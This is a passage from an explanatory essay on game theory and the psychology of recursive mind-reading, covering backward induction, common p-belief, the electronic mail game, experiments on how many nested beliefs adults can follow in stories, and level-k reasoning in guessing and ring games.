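| 1 | The other will defect in rounds 2 and 3 whatever happens now | Order 3 | Order 2 |

Ann will defect in round 1 on these grounds only if she knows that Bob knows that she knows there are three rounds, which is level 2 mind-reading. Hume's *Treatise* of 1740 contains a shorter chain of the same kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two farmers need each other's help at harvest, but their corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later crop expects that her neighbour will have no reason to help her once his own corn is in. So she does not help him, and both lose part of their crop.

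Dafoe and colleagues state the general rule. If players have mutual knowledge of the game's length to an order at least equal to that length, backward induction leads them to defect immediately. If the order is lower, the induction cannot fully unravel a cooperative equilibrium. (They must also know enough about each other's rationality, as the last column shows.)

A missing level of shared knowledge makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily likely. Suppose Ann knows that Bob knows there are three rounds, but thinks he may not know that she knows it too. Bob might then cooperate in round 2, hoping that she expects a longer game and will cooperate in return in round 3, when he plans to defect. This gives Ann a reason to cooperate in round 1. She loses half a point immediately by doing so, but if it leads Bob to cooperate in round 2, she can defect then and earn 1.5 points. Cooperating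 is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of this response is more than 1/3. Bob faces the same calculation in round 2, so Ann must think there is more than a 1/3 chance that he puts the chance of her cooperating in return above 1/3. The gap in their knowledge allows these beliefs but gives neither player a reason to hold them. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium if each player expects the other to defect whatever happens.

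Backward induction also depends on what players would believe after a surprise. Suppose Ann cooperates in round 1, which Bob was sure a rational player would not do. The argument works only if he still believes that she is rational. He could instead conclude that she is playing tit-for-tat, in which case he would do better by cooperating in round 2.

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, built a doubt of this kind into the game. Suppose Bob is rational, but Ann thinks there is a probability r that he plays tit-for-tat. If r is above 1/3, she will cooperate in round 2, because a tit-for-tat player would cooperate in return in round 3 and she could then defect for a payoff of 1.5. Defecting in round 1 would reveal that Bob is rational, and Ann would defect from then on, so he cooperates in round 1 to keep her unsure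 and defects in round 2 while she cooperates. At these odds, she also does better by cooperating in round 1. In longer games a much smaller doubt is enough, because the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game.

### When near-certainty is enough

In the electronic mail game, players with mutual knowledge at order 1 could coordinate while players with mutual knowledge at order 100 could not, so the number of orders is a poor guide to whether players can coordinate. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) developed a better guide, called common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if each player thinks it at least p likely, each thinks it at least p likely that all of them think so, and so on without end. This differs from common knowledge only in requiring a probability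 of at least p, rather than certainty, at every order.

In the Stag Hunt, the relevant probability is 6/11. Suppose each player hunts stag exactly when it is common 6/11-belief that there is a stag. Whenever that condition holds, each player believes with probability at least 6/11 that it holds, and therefore that the other will hunt stag, so hunting stag is a best response for both. Morris and Shin give the general result for games with finitely many actions. If an equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs is one in which each player would lose by changing strategy, it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief, for some p below 1.

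When Ann's single message arrives and Bob cannot reply, the presence of a stag is common 0.99-belief. Ann is 99 per cent sure that Bob has the message, Bob is certain, and both know how the system works, so the same figures hold at every order of belief. With confirmations, the presence of a stag is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. If it were, there would be a smallest number of messages that made it so. At that number, one player would think it more likely than not that the exchange had stopped one message earlier, when the stag's presence was not yet common p-belief.

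The exact definition also matters, because equilibrium depends on common p-belief rather than on a chain of separate beliefs. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) compares the two. In the chain, Ann believes the event with probability p, believes with probability p that Bob does, and so on. This is equivalent to common p-belief when p is 1. At lower values the two can differ, because someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of two things may be only 80 per cent sure of both. Morris constructs cases in which every belief in the chain is almost always held with near certainty, yet the event is never common p-belief for any p above one half.

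Near-certainty is also not enough when players can choose from a continuous range of actions. In Morris and Shin's example, two friends meet somewhere on a long street, with an open-air bar at one end for dry days and a restaurant at the other for wet ones. The local sees the weather, while the visitor has a forecast that is wrong with probability e. Each loses the square of the distance between them, so each does best to stand at the other's expected position. The gap between the local's dry-day and wet-day positions is therefore 1 − 2e times the gap between the visitor's dry-forecast and wet-forecast positions, and vice versa. Unless e is zero, both gaps must be zero, so the friends can only settle on one spot for all weather, even if the forecast is almost always right.

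### Remote beliefs that decide the outcome

Both stag and hare are rationalizable in the Stag Hunt, and the electronic mail game selects hare by introducing doubt at a very high order of belief. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that if the range of possible payoffs is rich enough, then for any rationalizable action, some small change in a player's beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. The change can leave all lower-order beliefs as they were.

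We can reverse the electronic mail game so that it selects stag. There is always a stag, but with probability 0.2 Ann is an enthusiast who prefers hunting stag whatever Bob does. Her computer starts the exchange only if she is not an enthusiast, and each message has a 0.2 chance of being lost. If Bob receives nothing, he assigns a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 5/9, to Ann being an enthusiast. That is just above 6/11, so he hunts stag. If Ann is an ordinary hunter and gets no reply, she assigns the same probability of 5/9 to Bob having received nothing, so she hunts stag too. The induction then runs through every message count as before, but now both hunt stag however many messages are sent.

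One pair of hunters plays the original game and another plays the reversed game, both with a loss rate of one in five. In each pair, both computers have sent 50 messages. Both pairs have ordinary Stag Hunt payoffs and mutual knowledge of this at order 99, but the first pair must hunt hare and the second must hunt stag. An observer who knew their beliefs only up to order 99 could not predict what either pair would do.

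Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that if an economist may be slightly wrong about what players believe, the only safe predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. Economists can make these predictions without the stricter definitions of equilibrium that some use to choose among rationalizable outcomes.

In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) objects that the theorem relaxes every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. For instance, if it is common knowledge that nobody is an enthusiast, the reasoning in the reversed game cannot begin.

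The theorem also concerns only the beliefs players hold when they choose, not how often they come to hold them. When one message in five gets lost, an exchange of a hundred messages almost never happens. Morris and Shin report a result by Kajii and Morris that accounts for these odds. If players start from a common prior and an event fails with probability d, then for any p below one half the event is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − d(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). Hare is a best response for anyone who assigns a probability of at least 5/11 to the other player hunting hare. So if Ann has only a 1 per cent chance of being an enthusiast, then under *any* system of messages there is an equilibrium in which both hunt hare at least 94 per cent of the time. The threshold for stag is above one half, so the result gives no such guarantee for stag, and rare stagless days can rule out hunting stag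 altogether if the messages are reliable enough.

### If players ignore remote levels

It is hard to believe that someone whose computer has received fifty confirmations would worry about the fifty-first. Dulleck (2002) takes this objection seriously in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*. He suggests that players see many levels of shared knowledge as very similar to common knowledge, and he studies players who do not carry out every step of an induction.

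Suppose that in the original game, with a loss rate of 1 per cent, Bob counts the messages his computer has sent only as "none, one, two, many". If his count is "many", he is 99 per cent sure that Ann's computer has sent at least four. If hers has sent at least four, she knows that his count is "many". There is then an equilibrium in which Bob hunts stag when his count is "many", Ann hunts stag when hers is at least four, and both hunt hare otherwise. They catch the stag on about 94 per cent of the days when there is one, because only the first six messages have to get through. Dulleck also cites an evolutionary model by Binmore and Samuelson in which players regain a cooperative equilibrium because attending to messages reduces their payoffs.

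So the paradox in its extreme form depends on players who count exactly, which people may not do but a computer program easily could. Part of the problem remains even with less careful players, because always hunting hare is still an equilibrium in Dulleck's version and the induction still holds at the low counts that Bob does distinguish. For both to hunt stag, Ann also has to know that Bob loses count. If she thinks he reasons exactly, she will expect him to hunt hare and do the same, even though he is ready to hunt stag.

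Cooperation changes more gradually in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who can carry backward induction back only two rounds have a reason to defect in the last two, but no proof that they should defect earlier. If they are otherwise inclined to cooperate, one more step of reasoning removes one more round of cooperation, which is a third of a three-round game but only a hundredth of a 100-round game.

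## How many levels can people follow in a story?

A computer can count fifty confirmations exactly, but how remote levels affect people depends partly on how many levels they can follow. Dafoe and colleagues say people can follow seven or more, citing O'Grady and colleagues' *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*. A later replication matched that paper's result, but people can answer many of the questions without following the whole chain. When other researchers wrote stories in which this shortcut usually fails, most adults got the level 5 questions wrong.

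### From children's stories to a test for adults

The standard tests of level 2 are for children. Perner and Wimmer studied it in 1985 in children aged 5 to 10. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, gave adults a similar story as a warm-up. In the story, John and Mary are helping an ice-cream man in the park. Mary goes home, expecting to find John back in the park in the afternoon. The man then decides to move his van to the church. He promises John that he will tell Mary, but forgets. When John calls at Mary's house, her mother says that she has just left to meet him. Mary is on her way to the park, but John thinks she is going to the church, because he thinks she knows about the move. Anyone who considers only what Mary believes will wrongly say that John expects her at the park.

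Valle, Massaro and colleagues say in *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (2015) that children can do this at around age eight. Wilson and colleagues cite other work in which many five- and six-year-olds succeed.

Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall published a harder test for adults in 1998, now known as the Imposing Memory Task. Their 77 participants listened to five stories about social situations. After each one they chose between pairs of statements, some about what the characters thought and some about plain facts, to check their memory. *The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016) includes a story from a later version. Sam needs a tax disc for his car and asks his colleague Henry, the office prankster, where to buy one. Henry sends him to a post office that has moved. Sam wonders whether Henry did this on purpose, but another colleague, Pete, doubts it. One level 3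 statement is that Henry knew Sam believed he knew where the post office was.

*Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports that accuracy on the questions about thoughts fell from 85 per cent at level 4 to below 50 per cent at level 5, which is no better than guessing between two statements. Accuracy on the factual questions stayed above 90 per cent up to level 6. Kinderman and his co-authors left out the participant's own belief, so their numbers are levels of mind-reading as defined here. Stiller and Dunbar extended the test to level 8 in 2007 and found that the level at which people failed was normally distributed around a mean of 4. For some years, then, the usual answer was that adults can follow about four levels.

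### What the Imposing Memory Task measured

A drop at level 5 is informative only if level 5 questions really need five levels. O'Grady and colleagues examined a set of the task's questions and found that 13 of the 50 about mental states could be broken into shorter chains. One was whether Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward, that Edward wanted to marry Susan, and that Jim would have liked to marry Susan too. The test's designers counted this as level 4, but it consists of three separate attributions, none deeper than level 2.

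Another seven of the 50 had no answer in the story. For example, participants had to judge the statement that Henry wanted to play a trick on Sam, but the post office story doesn't establish whether he meant to mislead him. In the version that van Duijn examined, participants were instructed to choose "false" when the story gave no basis for an answer, and 23 of 25 correctly did so. A careful participant might also choose "false" for the level 3 statement above, because the story contains no evidence that Henry ever thought about what Sam believed. The designers counted "true" as correct there, so some of the eight participants who lost the mark may have reasoned well.

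The factual questions were a poor comparison too. O'Grady and colleagues counted subordinate clauses and found a median of two in the questions about thoughts and zero in the factual ones. A participant can also reject a long factual statement because of one wrong detail. For example, anyone who remembers that the tax disc was for Sam's own car can reject the statement that Sam found the post office closed and failed to buy a tax disc for Pete. Some of the gap that Kinderman and his co-authors attributed to mind-reading could therefore arise because the questions about thoughts had harder grammar and offered fewer ways to spot a false statement.

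Unnatural wording may also have hurt people's performance. Van Duijn searched a ten-million-word corpus of spoken Dutch and found no sentence with four or more nested clauses about mental states. People follow complicated relationships in novels and gossip, but storytellers spread these over many sentences. He defends the broken chains that O'Grady and colleagues object to, arguing that they are closer to how a story presents its characters' thoughts. That is a fair point about understanding stories, but it doesn't make a broken chain a valid measure of depth.

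These flaws pull in both directions, since some make a question easier than its nominal level and others make it harder or impossible. Results from the task have also varied. Valle and colleagues gave an Italian version to 110 people from their mid-teens to their early twenties and found no drop at level 5. Average scores were 84 per cent at level 3, 87 per cent at level 4 and 85 per cent at level 5. (The spread of the level 5 scores is what a single right-or-wrong question would produce, so that figure may rest on very little.)

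The same people then read a story about three brothers and an object that gets moved, which works like the ice-cream story with one more level. They answered questions about the brothers' beliefs and justified their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1.5, they averaged 0.87 at level 2 and only 0.40 at level 3. These scores aren't directly comparable with percentages, because the scale gives credit for a good explanation. Still, it is odd that people who can handle five levels struggle with three. Scores on the two tests at level 3 were only weakly correlated (0.2), and the correlation disappeared once Valle and colleagues controlled for working memory and language comprehension. At least one of the tests was measuring something other than depth of mind-reading.

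### The study behind the seven levels

O'Grady and colleagues expected that the flaws had hidden people's real ability. They also suspected that people read minds better when they watch a social situation than when somebody describes it. So they wrote four new stories, each with a seven-level chain of mental states and a seven-level chain of something else, such as family relationships. For example, one man is Haley's mother's husband's sister's husband's father's wife's son. They filmed every story twice, once with actors playing the scenes and once with a single narrator.

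The participants were 66 students at the University of Edinburgh. Once the questions began, they could not go back to the story. For each of the 14 questions, they watched two short films and picked the one consistent with the story. The stories and questions were each either acted or narrated, and every participant saw all four combinations.

Participants answered about 90 per cent of the questions correctly. O'Grady and colleagues found no reliable effect of level on accuracy, and no reliable difference between mental and non-mental chains. As the level rose, people became less confident about mental questions, although they still got them right. They also replayed the answers more often at higher levels, except when actors played out a mental question. O'Grady and colleagues compare mind-reading to vision, which is complicated to describe but effortless to do, and suggest that mind-reading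 may be equally easy in the social settings it evolved for.

This conclusion depends on whether the questions required seven levels. In one story, Megan's sister Lauren wants to ask out Stephen, but thinks he prefers their cousin Elaine. Megan discovers that Elaine likes Bernard, that Bernard thinks Elaine doesn't know him well enough to date, and that Stephen knows how both of them feel. Megan discusses it with her friend Chris and decides to tell Lauren everything that evening.

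At level 5, one narrated answer was that Megan knows Stephen *is aware* that Elaine knows what Bernard feels, which is that she doesn't know him well enough. The other was the same except that Stephen *isn't aware*. O'Grady and colleagues argue that with pairs like this a participant has to understand everything after the point where the two answers differ. But both answers presuppose that Elaine knows how Bernard feels, and Jones and colleagues point out that a participant could assume that whatever the two answers share is true. The participant would then only have to decide whether Stephen knows about the situation, and remembering that he does takes one level.

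The level 7 question is whether Megan wants Lauren to know that the correct level 5 answer is true, which adds two more levels to the chain. The story ends with Megan planning to tell Lauren everything, so a participant needs only the first two levels to answer. Van Duijn found an even shorter way to answer. Each option includes an outcome (Lauren does or doesn't ask Stephen out), so a participant only has to know which outcome Megan wants. In the narrated level 7 questions for the other three stories, too, the two answers differ only in whether one character wants another to know about the situation.

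### Stories that expose a partial chain

People can sometimes answer a nested question correctly by following only part of the nesting, which is called giving a partial-chain answer. Wilson and colleagues judged that this and similar problems affected more than half the questions in O'Grady and colleagues' study and in Oesch and Dunbar's 2017 version of the older test. One of Oesch and Dunbar's questions was written to need nine levels. Wilson and colleagues listed the 16 shorter chains that a participant might follow instead, eight from the beginning and eight from the end, and found that 14 of them give the same answer as the full chain.

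Wilson and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to doubt the high scores. Suppose you are watching two people play hide and seek with two possible hiding places. Each player may believe that either place is the one being used, so at level 1 you have four possibilities to consider. Each further level doubles the number, because a player may also think that the other believes it is either place, and at level 5 there are 64. With A characters and L places, the number at level R is AL × (AL − L)^(R−1). A story with five characters and seven places gives more than 21 million possibilities at level 5. Nobody has to consider them all, since the events of the story rule out nearly all of them, and the researchers accept that requiring it would be very demanding. They ask only that a test catch people who stop short of the intended level.

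Their "Garden" story has five characters and seven places. Peter puts his drawing in a box in front of his family and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran look on. The wind then blows it under the car. The three adults see this, but Mary has her back turned. Mum goes indoors. Dad tells Mary that he and Gran saw the drawing move, and that she should put it in the kitchen. Gran goes with her, suggests the study instead, and then leaves. Mary meets Peter, and they press the drawing in a book in the living room. Once Mary has gone, Peter tells Mum that they pressed it and that he has since hidden it in his bedroom.

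The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the picture is. Participants chose from seven places.

| Part of the chain followed | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gran thinks | Study | She suggested it |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | Kitchen | He doesn't know that Gran changed the plan |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Under the car | She saw the wind move it, as they did, but left before they discussed the kitchen |
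| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Behind the bush | She has no reason to think that Mum saw the wind move it |
| **Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks** | **Little box** | He knows nothing about the trick |
| Peter thinks | Bedroom | He hid it there |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | Living room | They left it there together |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks | Little box | He told Mum about the later moves, but Mary wasn't there |

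A participant who starts with Gran and works back through Dad to Mum will choose the car, which matches what Mum thinks but is the wrong answer. Someone who goes one step further and includes Mary will choose the bush, which is also wrong. They reach the right answer, the box, only by also including Peter, who doesn't know about the trick. The design has one gap, because a participant who starts with Peter and stops at Mum or Dad will also choose the box. Two of the eight shorter chains give the right answer, so the story can overstate how well people follow the levels.

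In one of the older stories, four people are waiting for a job interview, and one of them, Gavin, boasts and belittles the rest. The level 5 question is what Gavin knows that Peter understands that Fiona supposes that Gavin knows that Sophie thinks. The right answer is that Gavin should be less condescending, and Wilson and colleagues note that every shorter chain has the same answer. Anyone who understands that the others find Gavin rude can therefore get it right.

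In the first study, 66 people in Britain, recruited online, answered one level 5 question on each of two older stories and two new ones. The text stayed on the screen, and each question had seven possible answers, so guessing would get about 14 per cent right. People got 80 per cent right on the older stories and 17 per cent on the new ones. Half the participants could earn an extra four dollars by answering everything correctly, but they did no better on the new stories than the rest (11 per cent against 23 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance).

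Such low scores might mean that the new questions were impossible, or that the older stories had tired or misled people. A second study addressed both possibilities by using only the new stories. Thirty people without special help got 15 per cent right. Another thirty had a practice story, a possible bonus of ten pounds, and encouragement to take their time and use pen and paper. They also answered questions at levels 1 to 4 on each story before level 5, so they could build the chain one mind at a time. This group got 45 per cent right at level 5.

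The average combines very different results from the two stories. With help, 19 of the 30 people got level 5 right on the Garden story. Only eight did on the other, a longer story about rival chefs and a prawn cocktail that keeps changing place, which is not reliably better than guessing. Most of the group were right on both stories at levels 1 and 2, but not at the higher levels.

### The replication

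Jones and colleagues repeated O'Grady and colleagues' experiment with written versions of the same four stories and analysed the answers of 117 students at the University of California, San Diego. One group chose between two answers, as in the original. The other group saw one answer at a time and judged whether it was true or false, so they couldn't look for differences between the options. The first group got 85 per cent right and the second 81 per cent, and both did better than chance at all seven levels.

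The students could also have learned the answer to one question from another, because the questions about a story concern parts of the same chain. "Elaine knows that Bernard feels she doesn't know him well enough" is the right answer at level 3, and it also appears inside both answers at levels 4 to 7. Since the questions came in random order, a student might have read it many times before having to judge it. But students did not improve reliably as they worked through a story's questions, and in the true-or-false group, accuracy on the first question after each story was already 79 per cent.

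Unlike O'Grady and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that accuracy on the mental questions declined as the level rose. Accuracy fell even faster on the non-mental chains, so the decline is not evidence that nested mental states are especially hard to follow. They also gave the stories to GPT-3, an early large language model, which matched the students up to level 4 and then fell behind.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people can track mental states through seven levels. In their true-or-false version, people can't compare answers, and their analysis suggests that people probably didn't succeed by learning from other questions. But people could still answer by following only part of the chain, because the statements are the same. For example, someone can reject the statement that Megan knows that Stephen doesn't know that Elaine knows how Bernard feels by remembering that Stephen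 does know. Jones and colleagues, who do not cite the 2023 paper, did not test for this, so they replicated only people's success on these particular questions.

### Why the results conflict

Guessing accounts for some of the difference between the headline figures. Suppose a share s of participants know the answer and everyone else picks at random from n options. The proportion correct is then s + (1 − s)/n. When 85 per cent are correct and there are two options, s is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5, or 70 per cent.

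| Study and questions | Levels | Options | Could people look back at the story? | Correct | Share who knew, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Grady and colleagues, all questions | 1–7 | 2 | No | About 90% | 80% |
| Jones and colleagues, paired answers | 1–7 | 2 | Not reported | 85% | 70% |
| Jones and colleagues, true or false | 1–7 | 2 | Not reported | 81% | 62% |
| Wilson and colleagues, older stories | 5 | 7 | Yes | 80% | 77% |
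| Wilson and colleagues, new stories without help | 5 | 7 | Yes | 17% and 15% | 3% and 1% |
| Wilson and colleagues, new stories with help | 5 | 7 | Yes | 45% | 36% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because people who don't know the answer may not guess at random. In the new stories, following a shorter chain usually leads to a particular wrong answer, so these people could do worse than chance. Only two of the thirty people without help got the chef story right, whereas random guessing would give about four correct answers. The share who followed all five levels unaided could therefore be as high as 15 or 17 per cent, or close to zero.

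The number of options cannot be the main reason for the conflict, because people still got 80 per cent right when Wilson and colleagues gave the older questions seven options instead of two. The choice of participants is not the reason either, since the same people did well on the older stories and badly on the new ones. Memory for the text also does not explain the conflict. O'Grady and colleagues' students did well from memory, and Wilson and colleagues' participants did badly even though they could reread the story.

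The two stories differ most in how far the characters disagree. In the story about Megan, nearly everyone in the chain finds out the truth, and each further level adds one more person who knows it. In the Garden story, every character's view of the others is out of date in a different way, so each further level changes the answer. Stories like Megan's mostly test whether people remember who has heard what, while stories like the Garden one require them to keep several conflicting beliefs apart and remember who holds each one.

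The new stories may make high levels seem harder to follow than they are, however. They have five characters, one more than the older stories, and the chef story is 459 words long, while the others are under 300. Even with help, some adults got level 2 wrong, though children can pass a simple story at that level. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the number of characters, places and events that a valid level 5 question needs. If they are right, some of the failures at level 5 also come from the complicated plot rather than the number of levels. But the Garden story is about as long as the older ones, and people without help also did badly on it (7 of 30 were right).

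The evidence is also thin. O'Grady and colleagues and Jones and colleagues used the same four stories, and Wilson and colleagues' stricter results come from two new stories, with about thirty people in each group. People without help saw only level 5 questions, so those studies cannot show whether they would have begun to fail at level 3, 4 or 5. In a small pilot in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people who couldn't reread similarly strict stories got about 9 per cent right at levels 4 and 5 combined. The help in the second study combined money, encouragement, practice and a step-by-step method, and Wilson and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these mattered.

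None of these studies combined acted scenes with questions that show when someone has followed only part of a chain. O'Grady and colleagues could therefore still be right that people do better when they watch a situation unfold, but their scores could be above 15 per cent and still far below 90.

### What people can do

In two studies, adults did far better than chance on questions that *mention* seven nested mental states, but neither study shows that they followed all seven levels to answer. On stricter questions, most adults manage level 2 with some help, even in a crowded story. At level 5, most fail without help, but a large minority succeed when given time, encouragement and a method. This evidence falls well short of showing that humans can follow at least seven levels.

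The older figure of about four is not a reliable fixed limit either, because it came from a test with many faulty questions. Wilson and colleagues see no limit in principle, and expect that people with enough time and motivation could go beyond level 5 by writing down who believes what. A reader working through the table above with a pencil can follow all five levels of the Garden story, and could add a sixth. But this work is slow and deliberate, unlike the effortless perception to which O'Grady and colleagues compare recursive mind-reading.

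The difference matters for theories of conversation. On one influential account, which Jones and colleagues summarise, Mary can let Peter know that her glass is empty only if Peter understands that she wants him to know that she wants him to know it. That is level 4, yet people make such remarks without thinking. Critics had objected that so much nesting is implausible, and O'Grady and colleagues thought their own results answered the objection. Wilson and colleagues' results revive it for any theory in which people use the same general ability to understand remarks and to answer questions about stories. Conversation may instead need less nesting than the account implies, or people may have a specialised ability for conversation that they can't apply to a puzzle about a drawing in a garden.

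## How many levels do people use in games, and why do they stop?

Players in a game decide for themselves how far to reason about each other, whereas a question about a story spells out the chain of beliefs to follow. Researchers therefore have to infer how far players reasoned from their choices. In most experiments, no more than two levels of mind-reading are needed to explain most people's choices. Some players stop there because they can't work out the next step, and others because they expect their opponents to stop.

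### Guessing two thirds of the average

Suppose each person in a group picks any number from 0 to 100, including fractions, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a prize. Level-0 players pick at random, so a group of them would average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3, so they pick 22.2. A level-3 player picks 14.8, and each higher level picks a number closer to 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

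Mind-reading starts with the level-2 player, who thinks that the others expect an average of 50.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play this game. Their first guesses averaged about 37, with many near 33 or 22, and nobody chose 0. Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so a player who guessed 0, the equilibrium, would have lost to one who stopped at 22.

When the groups played again, their guesses fell towards 0 over four rounds. But Nagel found little sign that people were taking more steps of reasoning. They seemed to start from the previous round's average instead of 50 and then reason about as far as before. A group can therefore approach equilibrium even if nobody learns to reason more deeply.

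### Expecting a mixture of players

It is odd for a level-2 player to assume that everyone else is a level-1 player. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, suggested that players expect a mixture of all those who take fewer steps than they do. In their model, the share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Someone who takes k steps knows the relative sizes of the groups below, but overlooks everyone who takes k steps or more. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the results of many games.

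With that average, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player therefore expects 40 per cent of the others to guess at random and 60 per cent to guess 33.3. The level-2 player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7.

| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | None | 50 on average |
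| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 34.3 | 22.8 |

Further steps make almost no difference. The group averages 33.5, so even a player who understood everyone perfectly would guess 22.3. In the simpler level-k model, someone who takes two steps and wrongly believes that everyone else takes one guesses 22.2. A guess of about 22 can therefore come from a shallow reasoner or a very deep one.

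### A game with almost no arithmetic

People might stop early in the guessing game because the arithmetic is tedious. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) avoided this problem in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

Someone who ignores the other player will ask for 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The best response to 11 is 20 again, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In its mixed equilibrium, players ask for 15 or 16 half the time, and for 17, 18 or 19 only 45 per cent of the time.

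Of 108 students, 74 per cent asked for 17, 18 or 19 shekels, which are one to three steps down from 20. Few went further, although the next step only requires subtracting one. Most students had good reason to stop there. About 30 per cent asked for 18, so a student who asked for 17 had about a 30 per cent chance of the 20-shekel bonus and would have earned 23 shekels on average, compared with only about 16 for asking for 15.

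### Why a guess does not reveal a belief

A guess in the guessing game doesn't by itself show how many steps of reasoning a player took. Someone who guesses 17 may have reasoned through several steps, but Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that 17 might also be her birthday or favourite number. Or she may have a vague feeling that the average will be about 25. To infer the number of steps from a guess, a researcher also has to assume how level-0 players behave, and different players may imagine them differently.

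Orders of rationality do not require that last assumption. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so a rational player has no reason to guess higher. If she believes the others are rational too, she has no reason to guess above 44.4, which is two thirds of 66.7. Each further order lowers the limit by another third. Researchers can classify each guess by the highest order it fits.

| k | Guess of a level-k player | Guesses whose highest order of rationality is k |
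|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 44.4 to 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 29.6 to 44.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 19.8 to 29.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 13.2 to 19.8 |

This method has its own bias, toward overstating how deeply people reason. A level-1 player expects random guesses and has no opinion about whether anyone else is rational, yet her guess of 33.3 puts her at order 2. Further down the table, each level-k player's guess likewise fits order k + 1. The highest order that a guess fits is therefore an upper limit on the reasoning behind it.

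### Ring games

To find where a person's reasoning stops, a researcher needs to see that person's choices at every step. In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015), each person plays every position in ring games, where a player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player in the ring.

In this small ring, Ann, Bob and Carol choose Left or Right at the same time, in two versions of the game.

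| Player | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 if she matches Bob, otherwise 0 | The same |
| Bob | 10 if he differs from Carol, otherwise 0 | The same |
| Carol | 10 for Left, 5 for Right | 5 for Left, 10 for Right |

(In a complete ring Carol's payoff would also depend on Ann's choice, but one action would still be best for her whatever Ann did.)

Only Carol's payoffs change between the two games, and any rational person playing Carol switches from Left to Right. Bob's payoffs stay the same, so a person playing Bob has a reason to switch only if he considers what Carol will do. A person playing Ann has a reason to switch only if she considers how Bob will respond to Carol. Kneeland assumes that people do not react to payoff changes further along the ring than their reasoning extends.

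| Order of rationality | Choices as Carol in games 1 and 2 | Choices as Bob | Choices as Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, Right | The same in both games | The same in both games |
| 2 | Left, Right | Right, Left | The same in both games |
| 3 | Left, Right | Right, Left | Right, Left |

A person has to make six particular choices to appear to be at order 3. Someone choosing at random would make all six only once in 64 attempts, whereas a random guess in the guessing game fits order 3 or higher about 30 per cent of the time.

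Kneeland's own ring games had four players with three actions each, so they could distinguish orders up to 4. She found that 93 per cent of people were rational and 71 per cent also believed that others were. The choices of 44 per cent also fitted a belief that others believed in rationality, and those of 22 per cent fitted at least one further level of belief. About half of the participants were therefore at order 1 or 2.

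These figures depend partly on the payoffs. In one of Kneeland's two rings, the equilibrium actions of three players also had the highest total payoffs in their tables, so a person who chose the row with the highest total would look like a deep reasoner. Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, removed this feature and still found more than 40 per cent of 95 students at order 3 or above. Jin then gave another 96 students a pair of rings in which some of the correct actions looked unattractive, with low totals and a possible payoff of zero. The share at order 3 or above fell to about 10 per cent.

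Kneeland's assumption about distant payoffs also held less well in the new games. It predicts that people who miss the equilibrium action will make the same choice in both games. They did so more than 80 per cent of the time in her data but less than 60 per cent in Jin's. Someone who switches for no particular reason can be hard to classify, and more than a third of the students in Jin's second group did not closely fit any order, although they were clearly rational when they played the last position.

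### The same person in different games

Cerigioni and colleagues tested whether people show the same order of rationality in every game, as they would if it were a fixed trait. Each of 229 engineering students in Madrid played ring games, guessing games, ordinary two-player games with four actions each, and "e-ring" games. The e-ring games borrow the automatic messages of the electronic mail game, but a player's payoffs depend on how many messages she receives. Like ring games, they test each order separately, but the chain of players is less obvious.

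The results varied a great deal between games. Of the 52 students who showed at most order 1 in both the ring games and the e-ring games, 85 per cent appeared to be at order 2 or above when they guessed two thirds of the average, but only 38 per cent did when they guessed one third.

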